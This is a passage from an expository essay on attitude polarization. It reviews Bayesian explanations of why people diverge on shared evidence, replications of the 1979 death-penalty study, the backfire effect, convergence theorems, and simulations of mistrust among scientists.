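*A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016), an earlier version of the argument, gives a small model of this. If safety depends on the backup system, a near miss is twice as probable when deterrence is safe as when it isn't. If safety depends on the primary system, a near miss is half as probable when deterrence is safe as when it isn't. Suppose Cara is 80% sure that safety depends on the backup system, and Dan is 20% sure. Before hearing of any near miss, both think there is a 50% chance that deterrence makes the country safer.

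| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Before any near miss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one near miss | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After two near misses | 0.68 | 0.32 |

An experimenter who recruits Cara and Dan after the first near miss will classify Cara as a supporter and Dan as an opponent. When they read about the second, each becomes more confident. Their opinions came from the way they already interpreted this sort of evidence, but it looks as if they are interpreting the evidence to fit their opinions.

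So a population polarizes only if the new evidence points in different directions depending on the background assumption and resembles the evidence on which people had based their views. If it doesn't resemble that earlier evidence, believers have no reason to react differently from doubters. In one of Benoît and Dubra's examples, people have formed their opinions from evidence that the background assumption doesn't affect. After seeing the new evidence, two-thirds of those who start at 0.67 become more confident in the claim, and so do two-thirds of those who start at 0.33.

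Benoît and Dubra also apply the idea to the death penalty, where the meaning of the evidence depends on why states adopt it. If they adopt it because murder is about to rise, then finding that murder rose in one state and fell in another is mildly encouraging, since without the death penalty it would probably have risen in both. If they adopt it for political reasons, the same finding is mildly discouraging. In Benoît and Dubra's example, everyone starts at 50%. A first study with this result moves one person to 50.1% and another to 47.9%, and a second, identical study moves them to 53.0% and 46.2%. The second study raises everyone above 48.5% and lowers everyone below it, so the population divides completely, but it moves neither of these two people by more than three points.

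Benoît and Dubra's account predicts that unfamiliar mixed evidence shouldn't polarize people who disagree. Theories of bias predict that it should, because people defend whatever they believe. Suppose people whose views on deterrence come from near misses read two arguments, one based on psychological experiments about risk and the other on brain research. They may well differ over which is more convincing, but that has little to do with whether they trust backup systems.

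Some evidence supports this. In 1993, Miller, McHoskey, Bane and Dowd found polarization over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, where participants who moved closer offset those who moved apart. They had no convincing explanation, but suggested people might have been less familiar with the arguments about affirmative action. A study by Munro and Ditto is less helpful. It used arguably unfamiliar evidence about stereotypes of gay people, and found polarization in one experiment but not another.

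The model also predicts that experts who share a body of evidence will be especially prone to polarize, and that people with strong opinions will polarize more than people with weak ones. Plous found the most polarization among people who were highly involved in the issue or had strong convictions, though a 1996 study by Kuhn and Lao found no effect of strength of opinion. A theory of bias would also predict more polarization among people with strong feelings, so these findings do little to decide between the two explanations. Benoît and Dubra acknowledge that they designed the model partly to yield the prediction about familiar evidence, and that none of the experiments they cite set out to test it.

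### Experiments that control what people assume

In the studies of capital punishment and nuclear deterrence, nobody knows exactly what the participants assumed, so Jern and colleagues designed a task that supplied the assumptions. They recruited 417 people online and asked them to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two "allozedic" (L1 and L2) and two "hypozedic" (Y1 and Y2). A chart showed how many of 1,000 earlier patients with the same symptoms had each disease. Participants said which class of disease they thought the patient had and how confident they were, saw two conflicting test results, and then answered again.

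The researchers' illustration of the task shows why the details of the tests matter. Suppose the chart gives L1 a probability of 0.05, L2 0.30, Y2 0.25 and Y1 0.40, so that a hypozedic disease has a probability of 0.65. A test names the right disease 70% of the time. (The charts in the experiment were more lopsided than this, to make the effect as large as possible.)

| Test results | Probability of a hypozedic disease afterward |
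|---|---|
| One for L1, one for Y1 | 0.82 |
| One for L2, one for Y2 | 0.50 |
| One for each class, naming no disease | 0.65 |

In the first row, the two tests can't both be right, and L1 is rare, so the test for L1 is probably wrong. Someone whose chart had the class labels swapped would become more confident that the disease is allozedic after the same two results. All three rows contain one result for each class, so a person who treated conflicting evidence as support for their first opinion would become more confident in every case.

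Participants responded to the difference. In the version where they had to say which test was more likely to be accurate before giving their second answer, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of the control group, whose tests canceled out. When they should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. The differences were in the same direction in the version without the extra question, and all were statistically significant.

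But many of the answers did not fit the model. Even with the extra question, most people who should have become more certain did not. Without it, 40% of that group became less certain, which was the most common response. In the control group, only about four in ten correctly left their belief unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that people take account of background information when evidence conflicts, and that some of them diverge for sound reasons, but it is poor evidence that they usually reason this way, even with a chart in front of them and nothing at stake.

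*Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants watched the same evidence accumulate. The paper examines questions that depend on two things at once, such as whether a country should help rebels overthrow a foreign dictator. Citizens have formed different impressions of the dictator over the years, and now they all learn about the rebels. As everyone learns more precisely how friendly the rebels are, one group can become surer that the rebels would be an improvement, and another can become surer that they would be worse.

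In a laboratory experiment, 48 undergraduates bet on which of two groups an urn belonged to. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls, and three-quarters of the balls in each compartment were the same color.

| | Mostly white | Mostly black |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly green** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Mostly red** | Group 2 | Group 1 |

Each student first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment. On its own, this draw gives no reason to bet on either group. Everyone then saw the same 14 public draws, which in some rounds all came from the black and white compartment. If these show that the urn is mostly black, a student who drew red should give Group 1 a probability of 0.75, and a student who drew green should give it 0.25. The two students diverge because they agree completely about what the public draws show. In other rounds,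 the public draws came from both compartments, so the shared evidence about red and green could outweigh the private draw.

The students behaved largely as the theory predicts. Disagreement became more frequent when the public draws were all black and white, and less frequent when they came from both compartments. The researchers built the background differences into the experiment, so nobody can object that these were invented to explain the result.

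The final bets give less support to the view that people who continue to disagree are reasoning soundly. Before placing them, the students saw the total bets that everyone had placed. A student who assumed that the others were reasoning sensibly could use these totals to work out what the others had seen, so the disagreement should have disappeared, but it remained in 9 of the 24 games. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's, even though the majority of bets had favored the right group in 21 games.

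Much of this came from the roughly 20% of students who had made a mistake at the start, favoring one group when their single draw gave them no reason to. They gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. Among the rest, the imbalance was too small to distinguish from chance. So sound reasoning can explain why the disagreement arose and grew, but it lasted in good part because some students reasoned badly and didn't trust anyone else's reasoning.

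### Whether the models can explain too much

The main objection to this view is that someone can always find a background assumption, after the fact, that makes a person's reaction look sensible. Several have already been proposed for the death penalty study. The students may have thought that experts disagreed with them, had in mind a scale of effects, or differed over why states adopt the death penalty. Benoît and Dubra's earlier paper adds that the students may have differed over whether left-wing or right-wing researchers are more honest. Each assumption would make the divergence reasonable, but the original study contains no direct measure of any of them.

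Some of the proposals are also strained. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, people read that church leaders had covered up new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Strong believers became more certain of their faith, and weaker believers became less certain. Jern and colleagues suggest that believers expect Christians to face challenges to their faith, so the story fits their worldview. With suitable numbers, this raises a believer's confidence from 0.82 to 0.87 and lowers a skeptic's from 0.18 to 0.14. But this explanation treats the story as just another challenge to Christians and ignores the evidence it reports against their belief.

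Jern and colleagues anticipate the objection. They say they offer their models as explanations that these studies can't rule out, without claiming that the models are correct. They add that the same methods can identify bad reasoning. In the diagnosis task, they could identify people who became more certain when they shouldn't have, and others who didn't become more certain when they should have.

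Some ways of updating beliefs are unreasonable whatever a person assumes. One example is a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin is red, black or green. A person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after the spin, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If every result would raise the gambler's belief, that average is higher than the present belief.

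This reply shows that the theory has content, but it doesn't establish any particular explanation of an old experiment. That requires knowing what people assumed before they saw the evidence. Plous did ask his participants whether the breakdown or the working safeguards mattered more, and their answers matched the direction in which their views shifted. But people could have decided that the safeguards mattered more because they wanted to defend deterrence, so the match is consistent with both theories.

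A better test would change the background assumption and see whether the divergence goes away. Benoît and Dubra suggest a similar approach to resolving lasting disagreements. They recommend first bringing people closer on the background matter, rather than giving them more evidence on the disputed question. An experimenter could tell half of a group why states adopt the death penalty, then give everyone the same two studies. If the background assumption is responsible, the people who were told should shift in the same direction, while the rest still move apart. If people are protecting their beliefs, both halves should move apart.

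## The view that shared evidence moves people in the same direction

Both explanations so far try to explain why supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved apart in a 1979 study, but critics of the study doubt that they did. Guess and Coppock argue that the study's design produced the result, and that people usually shift a little toward whatever evidence they see, even evidence they dislike.

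### Two faults in the 1979 study

Lord and his coauthors asked students how much their views had changed, but didn't ask for the views themselves again at the end. Coppock, whose dissertation *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016) reanalyzes the study, notes that by the end each student had reported on their attitude five times and explained it in writing. Someone who is repeatedly asked whether their views have changed may feel obliged to report a change. A supporter who marks +2 on the change scale may also mean only that they are still in favor.

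Lee Ross, one of the original researchers, later defended self-reports because they capture a person's own sense of how the evidence affected them. Comparing answers from before and after reading the evidence can also mislead, because regression to the mean could hide real polarization. Researchers in this field pick people with strong views, and some of those people gave an extreme answer partly by chance, so their next answer will tend to be milder whatever they read in between.

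The second fault is that the study had no control group. Every student read one study on each side, so there was no way to tell what supporters and opponents would have said without the mixed evidence. If researchers randomly assign the reading, the groups start out alike and regression to the mean affects them equally, so any difference in their later answers must come from the evidence or from luck.

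### Repeating the study

Coppock found seven published replications of the 1979 design. In all of them, people judged evidence more favorably when it agreed with their views. Five asked people how much their views had changed, and all five found polarization on at least one issue. Five, including some of the same studies, compared people's answers from before and after they saw the evidence, and none of these comparisons showed polarization.

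Four replications used both self-reports and comparisons of people's answers. One of them, *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993), found polarization over capital punishment in what people reported about themselves but not in the comparison of their answers.

In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) point out that someone who goes from a moderate view to an extreme one has polarized, whereas someone who goes from neutral to moderate has only worked out what they think. They concluded that genuine polarization after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently. They also suggest that people's views change because they think about the issue, rather than because of the new evidence. A study without a control group can't separate these two effects.

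Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people online, who were about as biased in grading the evidence as the Stanford students. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 4.0 for quality and the other study 0.8, while opponents rated them −0.6 and 2.3. The table shows how participants said their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to +8, alongside their actual answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

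| | 50 supporters | 68 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Reported change in attitude | +2.6 | −3.1 |
| Attitude before and after | 5.90, then 5.94 | 1.81, then 1.87 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence | +2.8 | −3.5 |
| Belief in deterrence before and after | 5.44, then 5.22 | 1.94, then 2.56 |

The self-reports point in the same directions as in 1979 and are nearly twice as large. Yet the average attitude in each camp barely changed, and the camps' beliefs about deterrence came closer together, though Coppock warns that regression to the mean could explain the narrowing. The attitude measurements are precise enough that a shift of much more than 0.3 points in either camp is unlikely, but very small shifts remain possible, such as those in Benoît and Dubra's example about why states adopt the death penalty.

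The replication also casts doubt on the idea that the details and criticisms drove the camps apart in 1979. This time, the reported changes were already +3.1 and −3.1 after the short summaries, and the details did not increase them.

### Assigning the death penalty evidence at random

The 118 people were one of six groups in a larger experiment. Guess and Coppock screened 1,659 people and invited the 933 whose views on the death penalty were clear and consistent. Of these, 686 took part, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents. (These counts come from the article's *Errata*, which also corrects some of the estimates.) Each person read two reports, each finding that the death penalty reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that there is no clear pattern. The table gives the average belief in deterrence, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Guess and Coppock's statistical model implies for four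 of the groups.

| The two reports | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Both against deterrence | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Both inconclusive | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| One on each side | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Both for deterrence | 5.4 | 3.2 |

Replacing two opposing reports with two supporting ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It also made supporters 0.68 points more favorable to the death penalty, but opponents only 0.23 points, and the estimates for opponents were too small to distinguish from zero. Guess and Coppock say that even the self-reports show people moving with the evidence when one compares groups that read different things.

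The two middle rows come closest to testing the 1979 claim. Both supporters and opponents were surer of deterrence after mixed evidence than after inconclusive evidence. If mixed evidence drove people apart, it should have made supporters surer and opponents less sure. After adjustment for people's earlier answers and other characteristics, the difference between mixed and inconclusive evidence was 0.28 points for supporters and 0.30 for opponents, though only the opponents' difference was statistically significant.

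Lord and his coauthors expected inconclusive findings to polarize people as well. If both kinds of evidence do so, this test would miss part of the effect, because it compares one with the other. The experiment can't show whether that happened, because no participants read about something unrelated.

### The minimum wage and gun control

Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment did have such a group. Each of 1,169 people watched two short videos. Some saw two in favor of raising the minimum wage, some saw two against, and some saw one of each. A placebo group watched videos about routine requirements of state minimum wage laws. Everyone then said what the federal minimum should be. The table compares their answers with those of people who saw one video on each side.

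| | Opponents | Moderates | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos for a raise | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |
| Placebo videos | −$0.60 | −$0.46 | −$0.49 |

All three groups moved toward the side they heard. Compared with no real evidence, mixed evidence raised the preferred wage by about 50 or 60 cents in all three groups, as the last row shows. Some of that increase may have come from hearing specific dollar figures in the videos. On a separate 1-to-7 scale of how strongly people favored a raise, mixed evidence made all three groups slightly less favorable, by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The groups' averages did not move in opposite directions on either question.

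The gun control experiment is a weaker test. In June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, 2,122 people in a nationally representative sample saw either no evidence or graphs from an invented academic article. One version of the graphs showed fewer gun deaths and assaults in states with stricter gun laws, and the other showed more. Neither version had much effect on an index of four policy questions, so we can't learn much from the experiment about whether shared evidence moves people apart.

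Guess and Coppock got a clearer result when they simply asked whether people supported stricter laws. The evidence against gun control reduced support by 7 percentage points among people who had favored stricter laws, and by a statistically insignificant 3 points among those who had opposed them. So supporters of stricter laws, who had the most reason to resist this evidence, responded to it at least as much as opponents did, although this analysis was not planned in advance.

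The three experiments produced 24 estimates of how supporters or opponents responded to evidence for one side. In 23 of them, people moved in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant.

### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, a form of backlash called the "backfire effect". They put their corrections in invented news stories about stem cell funding and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. If the effect were common, showing everyone the same correction could make both believers and doubters more confident.

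Backfire has proved hard to find again. Guess and Coppock recount that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on a range of issues and found backfire in only one. Porter and Wood later tested more than fifty corrections and, according to Coppock, found no backlash. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with them. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book by five political scientists, John Sides says that this collaboration and the book have "tipped the scales against backlash effects."

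One backlash, against corrections about vaccines, did replicate. In a 2014 experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and others, people with unfavorable views of vaccines became less willing to vaccinate after reading a correction of the claim that vaccines cause autism. Nyhan and Reifler found a similar effect in 2015 among people worried about the flu vaccine. The 2015 result is less certain in Coppock's reanalysis, but Coppock accepts that the effect is real.

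Yet the same people's factual beliefs moved toward the evidence. They became less likely to think that vaccines cause autism, or that the flu vaccine gives people the flu. Perhaps reading about one danger reminds worried people of others, so they accept the correction but feel less inclined to vaccinate.

### Coppock's wider set of experiments

Coppock's dissertation covers 20 survey experiments, with an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. None of the groups Coppock examined moved against the evidence. The later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the argument to more experiments and states it in a strong and a weak form. The strong form, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to refute, and Coppock grants that some of the experiments refute it. The weak form is that information doesn't move groups in opposite directions.

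One experiment used a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, that argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Participants rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among people recruited online, those who read the article were more supportive than those who didn't, by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among journalists, political staff and other policy professionals, the differences were 0.52 and 0.29. Ten days later, the effect in the online sample was 80% of its original size for Republicans and 58% for Democrats. Coppock finds that effects typically shrink to between a third and a half of their original size in that time, so this effect was more durable than usual.

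Coppock tested whether people who accept unwelcome evidence in a quiet survey would resist it in an argument, by putting some participants in a deliberately contentious setting before giving them information about global warming. They still moved toward the evidence. Guess and Coppock still think evidence might drive people apart where opponents routinely insult each other, but they leave that question open.

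These results count against the most pessimistic version of the psychological account, but they don't show that people are unbiased. The political scientist Andrew Little, another participant in Coppock's discussion, thinks it was a mistake to expect motivated reasoning to cause backlash. In Little's models, motivated reasoning often weakens the effect of evidence without reversing it. That fits the 118-person replication, where people graded the studies in a biased way but their views didn't move apart.

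The results also limit how much background assumptions can explain. Different assumptions can lead sound reasoners to read the same evidence in opposite ways, but if this had often happened between supporters and opponents on these issues, their average views should have moved in opposite directions more often than they did.

### What an average can hide

Suppose ten opponents of the death penalty read a study in its favor. Eight become one point more favorable and two become one point less favorable. The average rises by 0.6, which doesn't show that two people moved the other way. Experimenters can't identify those two, because they can't observe what each person would have said without reading the study. As Guess and Coppock acknowledge, their method can show that backlash happened but can't show that it never did. Their averages are compatible with Kuhn and Lao's conclusion that genuine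 polarization is infrequent but real.

Guess and Coppock looked for people who move in the opposite direction from the evidence, using a machine-learning model that estimates each person's response from traits such as age, party and education. They reported that 93% of people responded in the expected direction to evidence for a position, and 77% to evidence against it. None of the estimates in the wrong direction was statistically distinguishable from zero. According to the *Errata*, the 93% came from a single run of a procedure whose results vary, and ten new runs gave between 97.7% and 99.6%. The model can only detect differences related to the traits the researchers measured, so it may miss people who move in the wrong direction for some other reason.

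The spread of answers is another clue, because the standard deviation stays the same if everyone shifts by the same amount but usually changes if some people go up while others go down. In the minimum wage experiment, the standard deviation of the preferred wage was $2.77 in the placebo group and $4.28 among people who watched one mixed pair, with an older presenter on each side. On the 1-to-7 question, it was 1.64 in the placebo group and 2.09 after the same pair. Both differences were statistically significant.

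So this mixed evidence did push people's answers further apart, in the sense of spread. It doesn't follow that anyone moved in the wrong direction. If two people at $8 rise to $8.50 and two at $12 rise to $14, the standard deviation increases from $2 to $2.75, although all four went up. The other three mixed pairs produced smaller differences in the preferred wage, with standard deviations between $2.94 and $3.32. The death penalty experiment found no reliable increase. (For gun control, Guess and Coppock had to correct the published standard deviations because of a coding error.)

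### The gap that remains

In the death penalty experiment, supporters who had read two reports against deterrence still believed in it more (4.4) than opponents who had read two reports in its favor (3.2). In Coppock's discussion, Diana Mutz asked how parallel movement could ever produce consensus. James Druckman replied that, on Coppock's account, the original gaps do not shrink much.

As Sides pointed out, partisan gaps can grow when both parties move in the same direction, if one moves much further than the other. The flat tax article moved Republicans in the online sample about twice as far as Democrats, and since Republicans were already more favorable, the gap widened by about 0.6 points. In the minimum wage experiment, the result depended on how opinion was measured. When people named a wage, watching two videos for a raise instead of one on each side widened the gap between supporters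 and opponents by $0.80. On the 1-to-7 scale, the same videos narrowed the gap by 0.42 points, perhaps because supporters were already near the top.

The experiments also leave out much of ordinary politics. Coppock sets aside "group cues", messages about which groups support a policy, such as the party endorsements in Cohen's welfare experiment. Eunji Kim and Sides doubt that many political messages come without such cues. Sides also shared long-run polling data showing that Democrats and Republicans had moved together on gay rights and marijuana but apart on many other issues. Little saw no major contradiction between those trends and the experiments, because the two parties may be getting different information.

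## Whether more shared evidence ends the disagreement

The people in Guess and Coppock's experiments read two reports or watched two videos, and the camps were still far apart afterward. More evidence might have brought them together. Mathematicians have proved that people who follow Bayes' rule and see the same evidence will agree in the long run, but only under certain conditions. When a disagreement lasts, we can often work out which condition has failed.

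### Two theorems about the long run

Ana and Ben began with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 that a job-training scheme works. Suppose it does work, and that each study has an 80% chance of getting the right answer. After eight favorable studies and two unfavorable ones, Ana's probability is 0.9998 and Ben's is 0.998. They are still 3.17 bits apart in log-odds, but this close to certainty, that gap is a difference of only about 0.002 in probability.

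Joseph Doob proved a general result of this kind in 1949. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) applies it to a finite list of possible answers and an endless series of independent pieces of evidence. A person who follows Bayes' rule will almost surely become certain of the right answer, provided they gave that answer some probability at the start and know how probable each piece of evidence would be under each answer. The answers must also be identifiable, meaning that no two would produce the same pattern of evidence.

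The theorem puts no limit on how much evidence agreement might take. If each study had only a 52% chance of being right, Ben would typically need about 1,400 of them to raise his probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Few political questions have close to that many independent studies.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different theorem in 1962, about forecasts. If two people give zero probability to exactly the same events, both can be sure that their forecasts of all the data still to come will grow arbitrarily close as they watch the same stream of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, also gives a one-sided version. If one person has ruled out everything the other has, and more, only the first person can be sure that their forecasts will grow close in this way.

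This theorem doesn't require the answers to be identifiable, but it guarantees agreement only about future observations, not about the answers themselves. Suppose two spectators disagree about which chess player has the white pieces, and they watch a thousand games in which the players never swap colors. They would come to agree on how often white will be ahead, but still disagree about which player is better. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) make the same point in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* about economists, who want to know what a policy will do, not what the next researcher will estimate.

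### One question on one scale

Another theorem covers a single piece of evidence, so it doesn't depend on the long run. Suppose two people disagree about how well a child reads, on a scale with a fixed number of levels. For every level, the optimist gives the child at least as high a probability of reading above it as the pessimist does. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, say that evidence polarizes these two if it moves the optimist's beliefs up and the pessimist's down, judged by the same level-by-level comparison. They prove that this can't happen if both people follow Bayes' rule, consider the same levels possible, and agree on how probable the evidence would be at each level.

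The proof starts from the fact that a person's probability for a level rises only if the evidence is more probable at that level than the person expected overall. For the two people to polarize, the pessimist must not become less confident in the bottom level or more confident in the top one, so the evidence must be at least as probable at the bottom as at the top. For the optimist, the evidence must be at least as probable at the top as at the bottom. Since both people agree on how probable the evidence is at each level, it must be equally probable at the top and bottom, and neither person's belief in those levels can change. The same argument then applies to the next level in from each end, and so on until no level is left.

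The theorem does not rule out Jern and colleagues' four-level example, in which two conflicting studies made Alice and Bob disagree more about whether the death penalty deters murder. Alice's probability of a very strong effect rose from 0.60 to 0.81, but her probability of a very weak effect also rose, from 0.10 to 0.13. She moved toward both ends of the scale, which looks like a move in one direction only when the four levels are reduced to yes or no.

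The theorem is also consistent with models in which people disagree about a second question. It assumes that people agree on how probable the evidence is under each possible answer to the disputed question. The two doctors with the cholesterol result violate this assumption, because they disagree about the patient's blood sugar and so about how probable the result is for each disease. Baliga and colleagues call this sort of disagreement a likely source of polarization, "if unsurprising". They looked for polarization without such disagreement, and found that polarization can occur among people who dislike being unsure of the probabilities and therefore depart from Bayes' rule.

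### Two issues that go together

In most examples of reasonable divergence, people move apart on one question because they disagree about another. Danenberg shows that they can move apart on both questions at once. Lia and Hal are unsure which policies are best on economics and immigration. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but they learn nothing about which.

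| Best policies | Lia before | Lia after | Hal before | Hal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on economics only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| *Total for liberal on economics* | *5/8* | *3/4* | *3/8* | *1/4* |

Lia and Hal both cross out the two mixed rows and scale up the remaining probabilities. Lia's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, while Hal's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Each person's beliefs about one issue serve as background assumptions for the other. Lia thinks the issues are 60% likely to go together if the liberal economic policy is best (3/8 out of 5/8), but only 33% likely if the conservative one is (1/8 out of 3/8). The news that the issues go together therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor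 of the liberal policy for Lia, and 1.8 in favor of the conservative policy for Hal.

More evidence of this kind would never bring them together, because "both liberal" and "both conservative" predict exactly the same evidence. The answers are not identifiable, so Doob's theorem doesn't apply.

If Lia and Hal had instead learned that exactly one of the best policies is liberal, both would have assigned probability 1/2 to the liberal policy being best on each issue, and they would have agreed completely. Before finding out, each considers these two outcomes equally likely. So they can expect the gap between them either to double or to vanish, and on average to stay the same.

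With only two options per issue, news that the issues go together is essentially the only kind that can permanently drive people apart on both. With more options, other kinds can too, including news that rules out only the two most extreme combinations. In general, the news has to leave both ends of each scale possible and not favor liberal or conservative answers overall. It also can't imply that a conservative answer on one issue always comes with a liberal answer on the other.

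Lia has become more liberal on each issue, yet she now thinks it twice as probable that *both* best policies are conservative (1/4, up from 1/8). Hal's probability for that combination has also doubled. Danenberg also proves that a single piece of evidence can drive two people apart on each issue and on whether the conservative policy is best on both, but endless evidence of the same kind can't keep them apart on all of these. No evidence can drive them apart, even briefly, on all of these and also on whether the conservative policy is best on *at least one* issue. If a survey found people moving apart on all four questions after seeing the same evidence, something other than Bayes' rule would have to explain it.

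It is unclear how often people receive this kind of evidence. Danenberg suggests that people may learn that some combinations of positions are inconsistent, such as Marxist economics and strictly traditional social views. But most political evidence, such as a study of the minimum wage, bears directly on one issue. Voters may also notice that politicians who are liberal on economics are now usually liberal on immigration, but this pattern in politicians' opinions is weak evidence about whether the best policies go together.

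### When people aren't sure what the evidence means

Doob's theorem assumes that people know how probable each result is under each answer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a tiny doubt about these probabilities can cause more than a tiny disagreement.

In a version of their main example, Eva and Finn follow a series of studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. Eva starts with a 1/3 probability that it does, and Finn starts with 2/3. Eva thinks studies get the right answer about 70% of the time, and Finn thinks about 72%, each give or take half a percentage point. Both also allow a 1% chance that the studies are uninformative, in which case any percentage of them could favor deterrence, whatever the truth. The table shows roughly what Eva and Finn believe after an unlimited number of studies.

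| Share of studies that favor deterrence | Eva | Finn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 28% | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

If the share of studies favoring deterrence settles at 70%, Eva finds exactly what she expected and becomes nearly certain of deterrence. Finn expected 72%, and after enough studies he can no longer attribute the difference to chance, so he concludes that the studies are uninformative and returns to his prior. Whatever the share turns out to be, the gap between their beliefs is at least a third. Both can predict this, since each is confident of learning the truth and equally confident that the other won't. They still agree about future data, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies, and both expect about 70% of later studies to favor deterrence.

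People do reason like Finn, losing confidence as the evidence accumulates, though it may seem perverse. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country and suspect a secret weapons program. If they then find residue everywhere they look, they will start to suspect their instruments.

The result matters less in practice than it may seem. If 70% of studies favor deterrence, both Eva and Finn will be more than 99% sure of it after fifty studies. With these numbers, Finn would need more than ten thousand studies before he stopped relying on them. This fits another of the paper's theorems, which says that when the doubt is small enough, people's beliefs become very close and stay that way for a long time before they separate again. The problem also doesn't arise for every kind of doubt. In the paper's standard example, small doubts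 leave lasting disagreement if the probability of surprising frequencies falls only slowly as they get further from what people expected, but not if it falls as fast as it does under a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

Real disputes rarely involve thousands of studies, but the people in them often have much larger doubts about what the evidence means. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that a whole field's methods are worthless can start ignoring its findings after fewer than ten thousand papers.

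### Trusting people who already agree

In the cases so far, everyone has accepted the evidence as genuine. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulates a community of scientists who share all their data but trust it less when it comes from colleagues who disagree with them.

Each simulated scientist chooses between an old treatment, which works half the time, and a new one, which might be slightly better or slightly worse. The new treatment is in fact better. Scientists who believe it is better try it several times and report the results to everyone. Those who prefer the old treatment keep using it, so they produce no data about the new one. If all the scientists trust each other's data, they always reach a consensus, usually the right one.

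Mistrust enters through a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. If E is a colleague's reported result and *t* is the probability that it is genuine, a scientist's new belief in H, the claim that the new treatment is better, is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = t \times P(H|E) + (1-t) \times P(H|\text{not }E).$$

A scientist fully trusts data from a colleague with the same belief, so *t* is 1. As the distance between their beliefs grows, *t* falls until the data has no effect.

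In the paper's example, a believer whose confidence in a new treatment is 0.6 tries it ten times, and it works seven times. The believer's confidence rises to 0.88. A skeptic at 0.3 would rise to 0.68 if they trusted the report, but rises only to 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the skeptic will trust the believer's next report even less. The figures imply that scientists ignore anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by more than 0.5. After the same report, a skeptic who started at 0.2 would reach only 0.27, leaving a gap of 0.61. That skeptic would then ignore the believer's data unless a run of bad results lowered the believer's confidence enough to bring the gap back within 0.5.

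At every step in this example, both people move in the direction of the evidence. This is parallel updating, so an experiment like Coppock's would find no backlash. But the gap between them grows, even in log-odds, and it can become permanent. Experiments that show people moving in the same direction after one or two pieces of evidence therefore can't rule out a lasting split.

Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of the simulated communities split permanently, 40% reached the right consensus and 10% the wrong one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the choice of settings. The more reliable finding is that stronger mistrust leads to more splits and leaves more scientists with the wrong belief. If mistrust is mild enough that nobody ignores anyone completely, the community still reaches a consensus, though it takes two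 or three times as long on average. In a harsher version of the model, scientists treat a distant colleague's report as evidence against what it says. This makes the outcome worse, but experiments have rarely found this kind of backlash, so the version without it seems more realistic.

O'Connor and Weatherall compare their model to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians think Lyme infection doesn't persist after a short course of antibiotics, and point to randomized trials in which longer courses didn't help. A minority treat patients with antibiotics for long periods and say this works. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same articles. But the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects its critics of serving industry interests.

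The model shows how such a split could arise without dishonesty or wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that this one arose that way. Its scientists are all honest and equally competent, so mistrust can only do harm. In real life, some sources deserve mistrust. The tobacco industry set up a research committee in 1954 that selectively shared misleading results, and scientists who discounted its data were better off. O'Connor and Weatherall consider judging sources by their agreement with oneself a reasonable shortcut, though they don't claim it is fully rational. They suggest that a neutral group could review the evidence on Lyme disease, since each side might trust people whose beliefs were closer to its own.

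### How disagreements come in bundles

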